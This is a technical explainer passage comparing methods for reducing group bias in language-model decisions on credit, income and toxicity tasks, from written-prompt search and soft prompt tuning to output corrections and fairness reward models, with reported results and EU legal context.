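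EU law likewise restricts rules that name a sex, because Directive 2006/54/EC (employment) and Directive 2004/113/EC (goods and services, including credit) prohibit less favourable treatment on grounds of sex. Both also prohibit neutral criteria that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criteria are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. An EU lender may therefore have to address a disparity that the US credit rule would permit. Employers may take positive action for an under-represented sex, but the EU's Court of Justice has rejected automatic and unconditional preference, which a fixed bonus in a prompt would provide.

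The rules on measuring bias depend on the attribute. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to sex or age. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 10(5) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of these systems process specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be inadequate, and they must limit access and delete the data afterwards. The EU has been revising the Act since late 2025, including its timetable for high-risk systems, so a team should check the current text before collecting data.

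## Comparing the search with gradient-based prompt tuning

People can read a written instruction, but its effects are hard to predict from its wording. Soft prompt tuning replaces the instruction with numbers that people can't read. An algorithm can calculate how to change each number to reduce the disparity, instead of proposing a sentence and then scoring it.

### How soft prompt tuning works

Tuning starts by giving the soft prompt's vectors initial values, often copied from the vectors of ordinary words, and placing them in front of the record. The model labels a batch of training examples, and a formula called the *loss* measures how bad the results are. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly raising each number in the soft prompt would increase or decrease the loss, and moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers it. The model's own weights are *frozen*, meaning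 tuning never changes them.

Tian, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models*, used the plain version, which has no fairness term. They trained eight vectors to make a model classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. The training goal was to maximise

$$\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid T, x_i)$$

where $T$ is the soft prompt, $x_i$ is a text and $y_i$ is its correct label. Each vector contained between 1,024 and 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. Altogether, the team trained about 0.003 per cent as many numbers as the model had weights.

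Training for accuracy alone left group disparities. Tian and colleagues tested eight models on simple sentences about people of different ages and sexualities. The models wrongly classed sentences about homosexual people as negative more often than the average across groups. This gap was statistically significant in a net seven of the eight models with one training dataset and five with another. Soft prompt tuning therefore needs an explicit objective to treat groups equally.

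### Adding a fairness penalty

Cherepanova and colleagues added that reason to the loss. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, with 0 for women and 1 for men, and let $Y$ be the model's label, not the true outcome. For a batch of $n$ people, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i \;+\; \lambda\,\bigl|P(Y=1 \mid A=0) - P(Y=1 \mid A=1)\bigr|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to person $i$'s training label. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error. The second is the fairness penalty, the gap between the average probability of a positive label for women and for men. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts, and the team used 0.5.

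This invented batch has four women and four men:

| | Training label | Probability of "above the line" |
|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | above | 0.70 |
| Woman 2 | below | 0.40 |
| Woman 3 | below | 0.20 |
| Woman 4 | below | 0.10 |
| Man 1 | above | 0.90 |
| Man 2 | above | 0.80 |
| Man 3 | below | 0.40 |
| Man 4 | below | 0.30 |

The average probability is 0.35 for women and 0.60 for men, so the gap is 0.25 and the weighted penalty is 0.125. The prediction error is 0.299, which makes the total loss 0.424.

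Suppose a small change to the soft prompt would raise every woman's probability by 0.02 and lower every man's by 0.02. The gap would shrink to 0.21 and the weighted penalty to 0.105. The prediction error would rise by only 0.005, to 0.304. The total loss would fall to 0.409, so gradient descent would favour this change.

### Why the penalty uses probabilities

The parity ratio depends on the model's decisions, not its probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model in this example selects one woman and two men both before and after the small change above. A penalty based on these counts would not change, so gradient descent would get no signal that the change had helped. A count changes only when someone's probability crosses 0.5, and then it jumps by a whole person, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Average probabilities change smoothly, so the gap between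 them gives a usable slope except when it is exactly zero.

However, the penalty can reach zero while the selection rates remain far apart. If all four women had a probability of 0.45, and the four men had 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, both averages would be 0.45, but the model would select two men and no women. The written search avoids this problem because a script scores each instruction by its actual selection rates.

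The penalty can also target error rates. For equal opportunity, the averages would include only people who are truly positive:

$$\bigl|P(Y=1 \mid A=0, \text{truly positive}) - P(Y=1 \mid A=1, \text{truly positive})\bigr|$$

Equalized odds would add the same term for people whose true label is negative. Both versions need true labels, and both are noisy because a small batch contains so few high-earning women.

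### The direct comparison

Cherepanova and colleagues tuned soft prompts for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on all four datasets, but not for Mixtral 8x7B. Each prompt had 50 vectors, initialised from the text of the task instruction. Both models use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so tuning adjusted about 205,000 numbers for each prompt.

The team tuned the prompt on data from 1,000 people, labelled by the task model itself using its ordinary prompt. These *pseudo-labels* let the team simulate a case with no labelled training data, and they kept the tuned predictions close to the original ones. Tuning ran for 20 epochs (passes over the data) in batches of 50 for Llama and 60 for Mistral, which meant about 400 small updates for Llama. The team then picked one epoch's prompt by the same rule it used for written instructions.

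Soft prompt tuning took about 120 GPU hours for each model and dataset, compared with about 35 for the written search, according to the 2024 preprint by Cherepanova and colleagues. Both figures are for Tesla V100 chips, which were already old at the time. The number of model calls doesn't explain the difference. On Adult, tuning needs 20,000 training steps on single records, each using perhaps three times as much compute as an ordinary call, plus 20,000 ordinary calls to score every epoch's prompt on the 1,000 test people. This is equivalent to about 80,000 ordinary calls, fewer than the roughly 101,000 in a written search. The extra time may come from the heavy memory demands of training, or from trial runs to choose the settings, so the ratio could be quite different on newer hardware.

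These are the results for all three models. Each cell gives the accuracy, demographic parity ratio and equalized odds ratio, in that order.

| Task model and dataset | No fairness prompt | Written instruction | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Adult | 0.77 / 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.94 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.94 / 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, German Credit | 0.56 / 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.95 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.97 / 0.90 |
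| Llama 3 8B, Coverage | 0.62 / 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.59 / 0.97 / 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, New York incomes | 0.71 / 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.89 / 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, Adult | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.55 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.90 / 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B, German Credit | 0.62 / 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.97 / 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B, Coverage | 0.67 / 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.66 / 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.92 / 0.88 |
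| Mistral 7B, New York incomes | 0.76 / 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.71 / 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Adult | 0.79 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.95 / 0.61 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B, German Credit | 0.47 / 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.94 / 0.83 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Coverage | 0.65 / 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.99 / 0.90 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B, New York incomes | 0.71 / 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.92 / 0.89 | – |

The written instruction was more accurate than the soft prompt in six of the eight pairings that have both. Its average accuracy was 0.70, against 0.67 for soft prompts and 0.69 with no fairness prompt. The two methods were about level on parity, both averaging 0.93 when Mistral 7B on Adult is excluded. Soft prompts did somewhat better on equalized odds, averaging 0.86 against 0.82, although neither method optimised for that measure.

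The largest accuracy losses were on Coverage, where Mistral 7B fell from 0.67 to 0.56 with a soft prompt. Random guessing would score about 0.50 and satisfy parity, so part of the fairness gain may come from worse predictions. The good result for Llama 3 8B on German Credit may also be misleading. About 70 per cent of the customers in that dataset are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have an accuracy of about 0.70 and perfect parity. A soft prompt could have raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.66 by making the model approve many more people, without improving its judgement of risk.

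Soft prompts also failed to reach the 0.9 parity floor on New York incomes with either model. Mistral 7B's ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.85, though a change that small could easily be noise.

### Mistral 7B on Adult

This was the only pairing where the written search clearly failed to reach parity and gradient descent succeeded. The ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.55 with the best written instruction and to 0.90 with the soft prompt.

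The improvement lowered accuracy by eight points to 0.75, slightly below the score of about 0.76 that a model would get by placing everyone below the income threshold. Some loss was unavoidable given how unequal true incomes are in Adult, but Mixtral 8x7B reached a ratio of 0.95 with an accuracy of 0.78. The soft prompt also had a lower equalized odds ratio than the written instruction (0.62 against 0.77). The soft prompt is therefore better only for a team whose main aim is equal selection rates.

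It isn't clear why the search over written prompts failed here. If it also failed with a stronger rewriting model, that would be good evidence that some disparities can't be corrected by rewording the prompt alone.

### Was the comparison fair to soft prompts?

The weaker trade-off from gradient-based prompt tuning is probably not entirely due to the method itself. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that it could come from the pseudo-labels or from sensitivity to the training settings, and there are good reasons to suspect both.

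Pseudo-labels carry over the disparity that the penalty is meant to remove. Woman 2 in the example has a probability of 0.40 and the label "below" because the untuned model classified her that way. Raising her probability by a small amount $\varepsilon$ would cut the weighted penalty by $0.125\varepsilon$ but raise the prediction error by about $0.208\varepsilon$, so the total loss would rise even if she really was a high earner.

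This isn't peculiar to her. In a batch with equal numbers of women and men and a weight of 0.5, the two effects of raising a negatively labelled woman's probability $s$ are

$$\text{penalty falls by } \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{error rises by } \frac{\varepsilon}{n(1-s)}$$

The second is always at least as large as the first. If women are only a third of the batch, each woman has more influence on the gap, and the penalty outweighs the label until $s$ reaches one-third, which is still short of the 0.5 she needs to be selected. The loss therefore never pushes an individual woman's score far enough to change her prediction. Tuning can still improve parity because a change to the prompt affects everyone at once, and a shift that lowers the total loss may carry some women past 0.5.

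Using true labels would remove part of this conflict. For a high-earning woman whom the default model classified as a low earner, the label and the penalty would both push up her predicted probability of high income. They would still conflict for women who earn below the threshold, and Adult has many more of them.

Evidence from full fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights, also suggests that labels matter. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the whole labelled training set was significantly fairer than putting a few examples in the prompt in 13 of 18 comparisons. Adjusting the training data to reduce bias before fine-tuning cut three measures of group difference by about a further 40 per cent. These results don't show how much a soft prompt would gain from the same labels, since it has far fewer parameters to adjust.

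Cherepanova and colleagues also did little tuning, using one penalty weight for every model and dataset. Because prompt tuning is unstable and a single run could easily produce a poor prompt, Tian and colleagues tuned 15 prompts from different random starts for each model and dataset, and kept the five with the best validation accuracy.

Small batches also make the penalty noisy. A batch of 50 might contain 15 women and 35 men. If the probabilities vary by about 0.3 within each sex, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.09. When the true gap is smaller than that, the penalty will often push in the wrong direction. The batches also contained roughly equal numbers of positive and negative pseudo-labels, unlike the population, so equal average probabilities in a batch don't guarantee equal averages among real applicants.

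The search over written instructions also had more chances to get a good parity score on the test set by chance. It had about 100 instructions to choose from, while prompt tuning had soft prompts from only 20 epochs, and those from successive epochs tend to be similar.

However, the written search takes less computing time, so the comparison favours it more than the headline results suggest. In the time needed to tune one soft prompt, the team could have run three written searches and kept the best result. A fairer experiment would give both methods the same GPU hours, labelled examples and number of candidates, and would repeat each run several times.

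Another reason for caution is that the models are from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much better at writing and following instructions, which would probably help the search more than gradient-based tuning. No study seems to have directly compared the two methods on fairness with a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Hiding an attribute from a classifier

The penalty above compares two averages. Another approach trains a second model to predict a person's protected attribute and tunes the prompt to make those predictions fail. *UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2023) used this method on P5, a language model with about 110 million parameters that recommends films and insurance products.

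P5's prompts identified users only by number, but a classifier could still infer users' gender from the model's internal vectors for them. For gender in the film data, the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was 74.7 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Hua and colleagues then tuned a soft prompt to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{dis}}$$

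where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in the recommendations and $L_{\text{dis}}$ is the classifier's error. The minus sign means that a more confused classifier lowers the loss. Training alternates between the two models. The prompt changes while the classifier stays fixed, and then the classifier trains again on the new internal vectors. Without that second step, the prompt could merely exploit weaknesses in one outdated classifier.

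These results are for predicting the next film from a user's viewing history. The hit rate is how often the model's first choice, out of 101 films, was correct.

| Attribute hidden | AUC before (%) | AUC after (%) | Hit rate before (%) | Hit rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.7 | 54.2 | 30.3 | 26.8 |
| Age | 67.4 | 52.9 | 30.3 | 31.2 |
| Occupation | 56.5 | 50.0 | 30.3 | 31.7 |

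Hiding gender reduced performance by 3.5 points, while hiding age or occupation did not reduce it. One likely reason is that gender carries more information about which films people watch. In the insurance data, hiding marital status reduced the AUC from 76.4 to 50.0 per cent and the hit rate from 84.6 to 80.6 per cent.

A prompt of five vectors had 0.08 per cent as many parameters as P5. Longer prompts generally improved the recommendations but made the attribute easier to infer, and a larger $\lambda$ had the opposite effect. Hua and colleagues also trained a small layer to combine the prompts for separate attributes, so they didn't need a new prompt for every combination. With gender, age and occupation all hidden, the average AUC was 53.2 per cent.

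This is a different goal from equal selection rates. The classifier received only the user vectors, whereas the part of P5 that chooses a film also uses the viewing-history vectors, so recommendations could still differ between women and men. To target demographic parity, the classifier should be trained to infer the attribute from the final prediction.

### Using gradients to choose words

In *Fairness Reprogramming*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did use the final prediction, and they also found a way to turn a soft prompt into real words. For their main experiment on text, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to detect toxic comments. They then froze it and added a five-word *trigger* to the end of every comment.

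For each of the five positions, the algorithm stores a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The soft version of the trigger gives BERT an average of the words' vectors, weighted by these probabilities, while the word version gives it only the most likely word in each position. Choosing one word, like counting decisions, is a discrete step, so it has no useful gradient. The algorithm therefore updates the probabilities as though it hadn't chosen a single word, which is called a *straight-through* estimate.

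The loss again combines prediction error with a term for a second model that predicts the group. This second model receives only BERT's prediction for demographic parity, and also the true label for equalized odds. If the second model can do no better than chance, BERT's predictions satisfy the chosen measure.

The table shows the results for equalized odds on CivilComments. The bias score adds up how far each group's error rates are from the overall rates, so zero is ideal.

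| Method | Penalty weight | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | – | 0.923 | 0.054 |
| Soft trigger | 50 | 0.917 | 0.011 |
| Word trigger | 20 | 0.918 | 0.034 |
| Word trigger | 1,200 | 0.901 | 0.014 |
| Fine-tuning the whole classifier | 0.7 | 0.924 | 0.042 |
| Fine-tuning the whole classifier | 1.0 | 0.888 | 0.000 |

The soft trigger removed about four-fifths of the measured bias and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The word trigger reduced bias by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, probably because there are far fewer real words to choose from than arbitrary vectors. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the bias scores for the best triggers varied by about 0.01 between runs, so it is uncertain which of the two reduced bias more.

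Only 11.3 per cent of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would be right 88.7 per cent of the time and have no bias. Fine-tuning with a weight of 1.0 gives almost exactly this result, as the last row shows. A gradient method can therefore reach the same useless solution as a search over written prompts, and a small change in the weight can be enough to cause this.

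The penalty weight isn't a precise control either. When Zhang and colleagues raised it for the soft trigger from 0.1 to 10, the bias score rose from 0.026 to 0.042, then fell to 0.025 at a weight of 20 and 0.011 at 50. A team would need to test several weights.

The triggers consist of real words but make no sense as instructions. For example, adding "paul long course parish body" to the harmless comment "muslims need to take a look in the mirror" lowered the predicted probability of toxicity from 0.149 to 0.073. Zhang and colleagues found that a separate classifier, given only this trigger, identified it as Christian with 98 per cent confidence. They explain that the trigger acts as a strong false signal about religion that outweighs the real signal in the comment, so BERT treats all comments as though they concerned the same group. The method depends on the trigger being absent from BERT's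 training data, since BERT could otherwise have learned to ignore it.

A reviewer could read those five words but would learn almost nothing about the rule they produce. For a loan application, the equivalent might be a few words that make every applicant look male.

Gradients can also guide edits to an ordinary instruction. In *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to estimate which segments of a prompt matter most. This takes one forward and one backward pass through a model, instead of a separate test for every segment. A language model then proposes edits, and several small models score them so that the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks. The method consistently improved results on maths, reasoning, instruction-following and safety tests.

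None of those tests measured group fairness, but the same idea could help the fairness search find which parts of a prompt contribute most to the disparity. A gradient of the parity penalty might, for example, identify the hint about marriage in the Adult task instruction. The rewriting model could then change that hint instead of adding a sentence to counteract it. The team would need an open model to calculate the gradients, and would have to check that the edit also helped on the model it planned to use.

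### Noisy labels and new models

Most research on worst-group accuracy concerns image classifiers, which can do well on average and badly on one group. In one test in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024), a pretrained model had an average accuracy of 90.1 per cent but 49.0 per cent on its worst group. The paper reports that its tuned prompts gave better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training or GroupDRO, a standard method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest error.

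It also found that prompt tuning was more robust to wrong labels than retraining only the model's last layers. The methods performed comparably with 20 per cent label noise, but the alternatives deteriorated much more as the noise increased. This is mildly reassuring about pseudo-labels, but their errors are more likely to follow the model's existing bias, and robustness to random errors doesn't guarantee robustness to systematic ones.

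Group labels may also be missing. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) used guessed group labels to adapt an image-and-text model. The model's worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as fewer than 10 per cent of those labels were wrong. A team that has to infer applicants' sex or ethnicity should therefore check the error rate of its guesses before relying on any of these penalties.

A soft prompt is harder to move to another model than a written instruction. The new model must use vectors of the same length, and even then the numbers may represent something different. A soft prompt tuned for Llama 3 8B has vectors of the right length for Mistral 7B, but there is no reason to expect it to work there. Zhang and colleagues found that their triggers worked about as well on a second copy of the classifier, trained from a different random seed. This is encouraging for routine retraining, but switching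 to another company's model is a much harder test. Written instructions are easy to move, though Marchenko and Somov found that none of their four significant gains persisted after the move.

*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) found that soft prompts kept working on other datasets for the same type of task, but not on examples designed to fool the model. It measured only accuracy, so its results don't rule out a fairness gain disappearing when the mix of applicants changes.

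### Which method to use

The choice between the two methods usually depends on access to the task model, since soft prompt tuning is rarely possible when the model is closed. Zhang and colleagues tried estimating gradients from a classifier's outputs alone, which still improved fairness on face images but greatly reduced accuracy.

With an open model, the search over written prompts is the more sensible first choice. It was cheaper and usually more accurate in the only direct comparison, and reviewers can at least read the prompt it produces. Soft prompt tuning is worth trying if the search leaves a large disparity, as it did with Mistral 7B on Adult, and especially if the team has true labels. With a soft prompt, reviewers would have to rely entirely on tests of the model's behaviour, such as attribute swaps and selection rates for smaller groups.

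| | Written search | Soft prompt | Words chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Predictions only | The model's internals | The internals of the task model or a close substitute |
| Labels | None for parity; some to check accuracy | None with pseudo-labels, but true labels would probably help | About 45,000 true labels on CivilComments, though 1 per cent of them still reduced bias |
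| Cost per model and dataset | About 35 GPU hours | About 120 GPU hours | No comparable figure |
| Readability | A sentence whose meaning may not match its effect | None | Real words with no useful meaning |
| Control of the trade-off | A choice among finished candidates | A penalty weight, which needs several trial runs | A penalty weight, with a higher cost in accuracy |
| Transfer to another model | Easy to try, but gains often disappear | Only if the vectors fit, and probably only to a close relative | Worked on a retrained copy of the same classifier |

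## Remedies that do not rewrite the instruction

When a fairness instruction works, it shifts predictions for one group by an unpredictable amount. If the task model returns probabilities and the team knows each applicant's group, the team can make the shift directly by giving each group its own cut-off. Suppose the model gives 35 per cent of men but only 23 per cent of women a probability above 0.5 of earning more than $50,000, and gives 35 per cent of women a probability above 0.38. Lowering the women's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.38 equalises the selection rates without a rewriting model, a search or any true labels.

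Hardt and colleagues proposed group-specific cut-offs for equalized odds, which requires labels. Cherepanova and colleagues did not test these cut-offs, although they had already computed label probabilities for their open models. Their results therefore don't show that searching for a sentence is better than using cut-offs, which is much simpler.

Cut-offs have practical and legal obstacles. Some closed models return only a label, and many organisations don't know an applicant's group when they make the decision. The credit and employment rules described earlier also largely forbid a lower cut-off for one sex. The remedies below avoid some of the practical obstacles, but none settles the legal question.

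### Choosing the examples in the prompt

A *few-shot* prompt shows the model several solved examples before the new case. Cherepanova and colleagues used these examples to adjust each group's selection rate. For each person, a script finds the most similar people of the same sex, labels them with the task model's earlier predictions, and controls the share of examples with the positive label. The team tried six shares for each sex, from 10 to 100 per cent, and chose among the 36 combinations by the same rule they used for written instructions.

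Raising the share of positive examples raised the group's selection rate for every model and dataset. With Llama 3 8B on Adult, it could push the women's rate above the men's. Randomly chosen examples with the same shares had no clear effect, so the examples have to resemble the person. These are the accuracy and parity ratio for each chosen combination:

| Task model | Adult | German Credit | Coverage | New York incomes |
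|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.73 / 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.95 | 0.66 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.99 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.76 / 0.91 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 0.93 | 0.73 / 0.93 |

With few-shot examples, all twelve cases reached the 0.9 floor, compared with eleven for the written search, though average accuracy was slightly lower (0.68 against 0.70). For Mistral 7B on Adult, the written search reached a ratio of only 0.55. Few-shot examples raised it to 0.93 and kept accuracy at 0.80, so a prompt in ordinary words could fix this disparity.

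Few-shot prompting can improve the parity ratio while worsening another fairness measure. For Mistral 7B on New York incomes, the parity ratio rose from 0.86 to 0.99, but the equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. Few-shot prompting also took about 60 GPU hours per run, compared with 35 for the search that rewrites the instruction, and it makes the prompt longer for every later prediction. It requires the person's sex at prediction time and deliberately shows the model different examples for women and men.

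Other ways of choosing examples are less dependable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples per prompt. On Adult, random examples reduced the difference between men's and women's selection rates from 0.262 to 0.145. Reversing the labels of some examples reduced it only to 0.210 and cut accuracy from 0.768 to 0.703. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, reversed labels lowered accuracy to 0.438, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

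Past mistakes can also serve as examples. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 400 intensive-care cases in which a model had misjudged the patient's risk of death. For each new patient, a script looked for a similar past case and added it to the prompt with the true outcome. With Qwen3-32B, this raised the AUC for ranking patients by risk from 0.806 to 0.873. A plain instruction not to use age, sex or ethnicity lowered the AUC to 0.791.

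The fairness results look impressive until one checks how the gaps closed. This table gives the percentage of deaths that the model failed to predict:

| Group | Ordinary prompt | With a past case |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6 | 25.9 |
| Women | 22.3 | 25.6 |
| White patients | 25.1 | 25.3 |
| Black patients | 19.3 | 24.8 |

The gap between white and Black patients almost disappeared because the model missed more deaths among Black patients, which is levelling down. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method caught 85 per cent of deaths overall, which is inconsistent with missing about 26 per cent among both men and women.

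### Letting the model revise a batch

*Self-refinement* gives the model the tally that it lacks when each call contains one record. The model predicts for 40 people at once, calculates each group's selection rate and, if the rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, changes the predictions for people near the decision boundary. Cherepanova and colleagues tested this on their two larger models:

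| Task model and dataset | Accuracy | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, Adult | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet, German Credit | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet, Coverage | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet, New York incomes | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.82 → 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B, Adult | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.89 |
| Llama 3 70B, German Credit | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.85 → 0.92 |
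| Llama 3 70B, Coverage | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B, New York incomes | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.84 → 0.87 |

Claude came very close to parity on Adult, but its accuracy fell below the 0.76 it would get by predicting that everyone is under the income threshold. On Coverage, both models' predictions became less equal across groups.

The small batch is probably part of the problem. A batch of 40 people from the Adult dataset contains about 13 women. Even if a model selected 30 per cent of each sex in the long run, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 15 points in roughly a third of batches, and the model would then change predictions unnecessarily. A person's result also depends on who else is in the batch, so two people with the same record can get different answers.

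Cherepanova and colleagues recommend self-refinement for large models and limited budgets because it handles many people per call. But if the model returns probabilities, a script can make the same kind of correction over the whole pool of applicants without miscounting.

### Requests, penalties and corrections compared

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* compares asking a model to be fair with enforcing fairness. Atwood and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2 S whether online comments were toxic. It wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned Muslims 1.89 times as often as those that mentioned Christians, and harmless comments that mentioned Jewish people 1.48 times as often. A second classifier, trained on the model's internal activations, performed better overall but was more unequal, with ratios of 2.24 for comments that mentioned Muslims and 1.71 for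 those that mentioned Jewish people.

The team added one of three sentences to the prompt, asking the model to be as fair as possible, to be fair about religious groups, or to be fair about the particular group, such as Jewish people. False positive rates for the Muslim and Jewish groups remained about 40 per cent above the Christian rate. Each request either improved performance but left the gap wide, or narrowed the gap but made the classifier worse. This method also has no setting for practitioners to adjust.

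The training penalty, called MinDiff, does have one. It adds a term to the usual prediction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda D$$

Here $D$ measures how differently the classifier's probabilities are distributed for harmless comments about the two groups. Comparing whole distributions avoids the weakness of the soft-prompt penalty, which compared only averages. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness. The penalty requires training, so Atwood and colleagues could apply it only to the classifier built on activations.

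The output correction, called FRAPPÉ, leaves the original model alone. A small second model learns a correction $c(x)$ for each comment $x$, and a script adds it to the original log-odds of "toxic":

$$z_{\text{new}}(x) = z_{\text{old}}(x) + c(x)$$

Training the second model minimises the sum of $\lambda D$ and the change from the original predictions. The method needs group labels during training but not afterwards, because the correction depends only on the text. It also needs the original model's probabilities.

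The correction narrowed the gap for the prompted classifier without a severe loss of performance. For the classifier built on activations, both methods worked better than the requests, and the penalty generally gave the better trade-off. A correction trained on PaLM 2 S also improved fairness when applied unchanged to the larger PaLM 2 L, though performance fell more there. This transfer result is more encouraging than those for optimised prompts applied to new models.

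These results are strong evidence against relying on a simple request in the prompt, but they provide little evidence about automated search, because Atwood and colleagues tested three fixed sentences and left automated prompt generation for future work. The comparison was also uneven, since the trained methods could use about 405,000 labelled comments and the requests used none. All the results come from one dataset and one family of models from 2023.

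### Correcting a closed model when the group is unknown

A correction can work even if the team has no access to a model's internals and doesn't know a new applicant's group. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, ask the model to estimate the group as well as the outcome. On Adult, they remove sex and race from the record and ask three multiple-choice questions:

- Is this person's income above $50,000?
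- If it is above, what is the person's sex?
- If it is not above, what is the person's sex?

Suppose the model gives a 48 per cent chance of a high income, a 35 per cent chance that the person is a woman if the income is high, and 60 per cent if it is low. Multiplying these gives four probabilities:

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 0.168 | 0.312 |
| Below the line | 0.312 | 0.208 |

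The team adjusts these estimates to match labelled examples and then fits a small fair classifier to the four numbers. For demographic parity, the most accurate rule has a simple form. If $p$ is the probability of a high income, $w$ is the probability that the person is a woman, and $q_w$ and $q_m$ are the shares of women and men in the population, the rule selects the person when

$$(2p - 1) + \mu\left(\frac{w}{q_w} - \frac{1-w}{q_m}\right) > 0$$

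On its own, the first part applies the ordinary cut-off of 0.5. The second adds a bonus, with its size set by $\mu$, for records that look like a woman's. With $w = 0.48$, a population that is 33 per cent women and $\mu = 0.1$, the first part is −0.04 and the second is about 0.07, so this person moves from rejected to selected.

Xian and colleagues tested the approach on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open models, and it gave good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness throughout. Leaving out the questions about the group nearly always made the results worse. One exception was COMPAS, where the model guessed race poorly, so its guesses added little.

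The method needs only a small number of past cases with known outcomes and groups. On the Adult dataset, with fewer than 1,000 training examples, classifiers built on the model's four estimates did better than those built on the original columns or on the model's activations. With more examples, the classifiers built on the estimates stopped improving and the alternatives overtook them. Because the correction refits the model's probabilities, it is less sensitive to the prompt's wording. However, a rule that uses a prediction of someone's sex to adjust the decision could face the same legal objections as one that uses the sex recorded on a form.

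### Reweighting chains of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, sampling several chains of reasoning and taking a vote often improves accuracy, but voting doesn't remove a bias that many of the chains share. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, keep the vote but give biased chains less weight.

They trained a small model, the *fairness reward model*, on 255,000 reasoning steps that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as biased or unbiased. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 75 per cent of a sample, while people agreed with one another on 88 per cent. At prediction time, the task model writes 32 chains. The reward model scores every step, and a chain's score $r_k$ is the average. Its weight in the vote is

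$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

where a lower $\tau$ favours high-scoring chains more strongly. In one COMPAS example, a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.931 and one that counted it as a risk factor scored 0.699. At the usual setting of $\tau = 0.2$, the neutral chain gets 3.2 times as much weight. At 0.8 it gets only 1.3 times as much.

Without retraining for the new tasks, the method reduced the gap in false positives between Black and white defendants on COMPAS by 25 to 75 per cent, with no significant loss of accuracy. It narrowed gaps in toxicity detection by up to 40 per cent. A large disparity remained for comments about religion, where the equalized odds gap started above 60 percentage points and fell by a little more than ten. A prompt that told the model to avoid biased reasoning improved fairness in some cases but greatly reduced accuracy.

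The reward model's only input is the text of a chain, so it has no information about the groups' selection rates. It also weights every step equally. In one pair of chains, the first mentioned a racial statistic but based its conclusion on other grounds, while the second used race in its conclusion. Their scores were almost identical, at 0.744 and 0.745.

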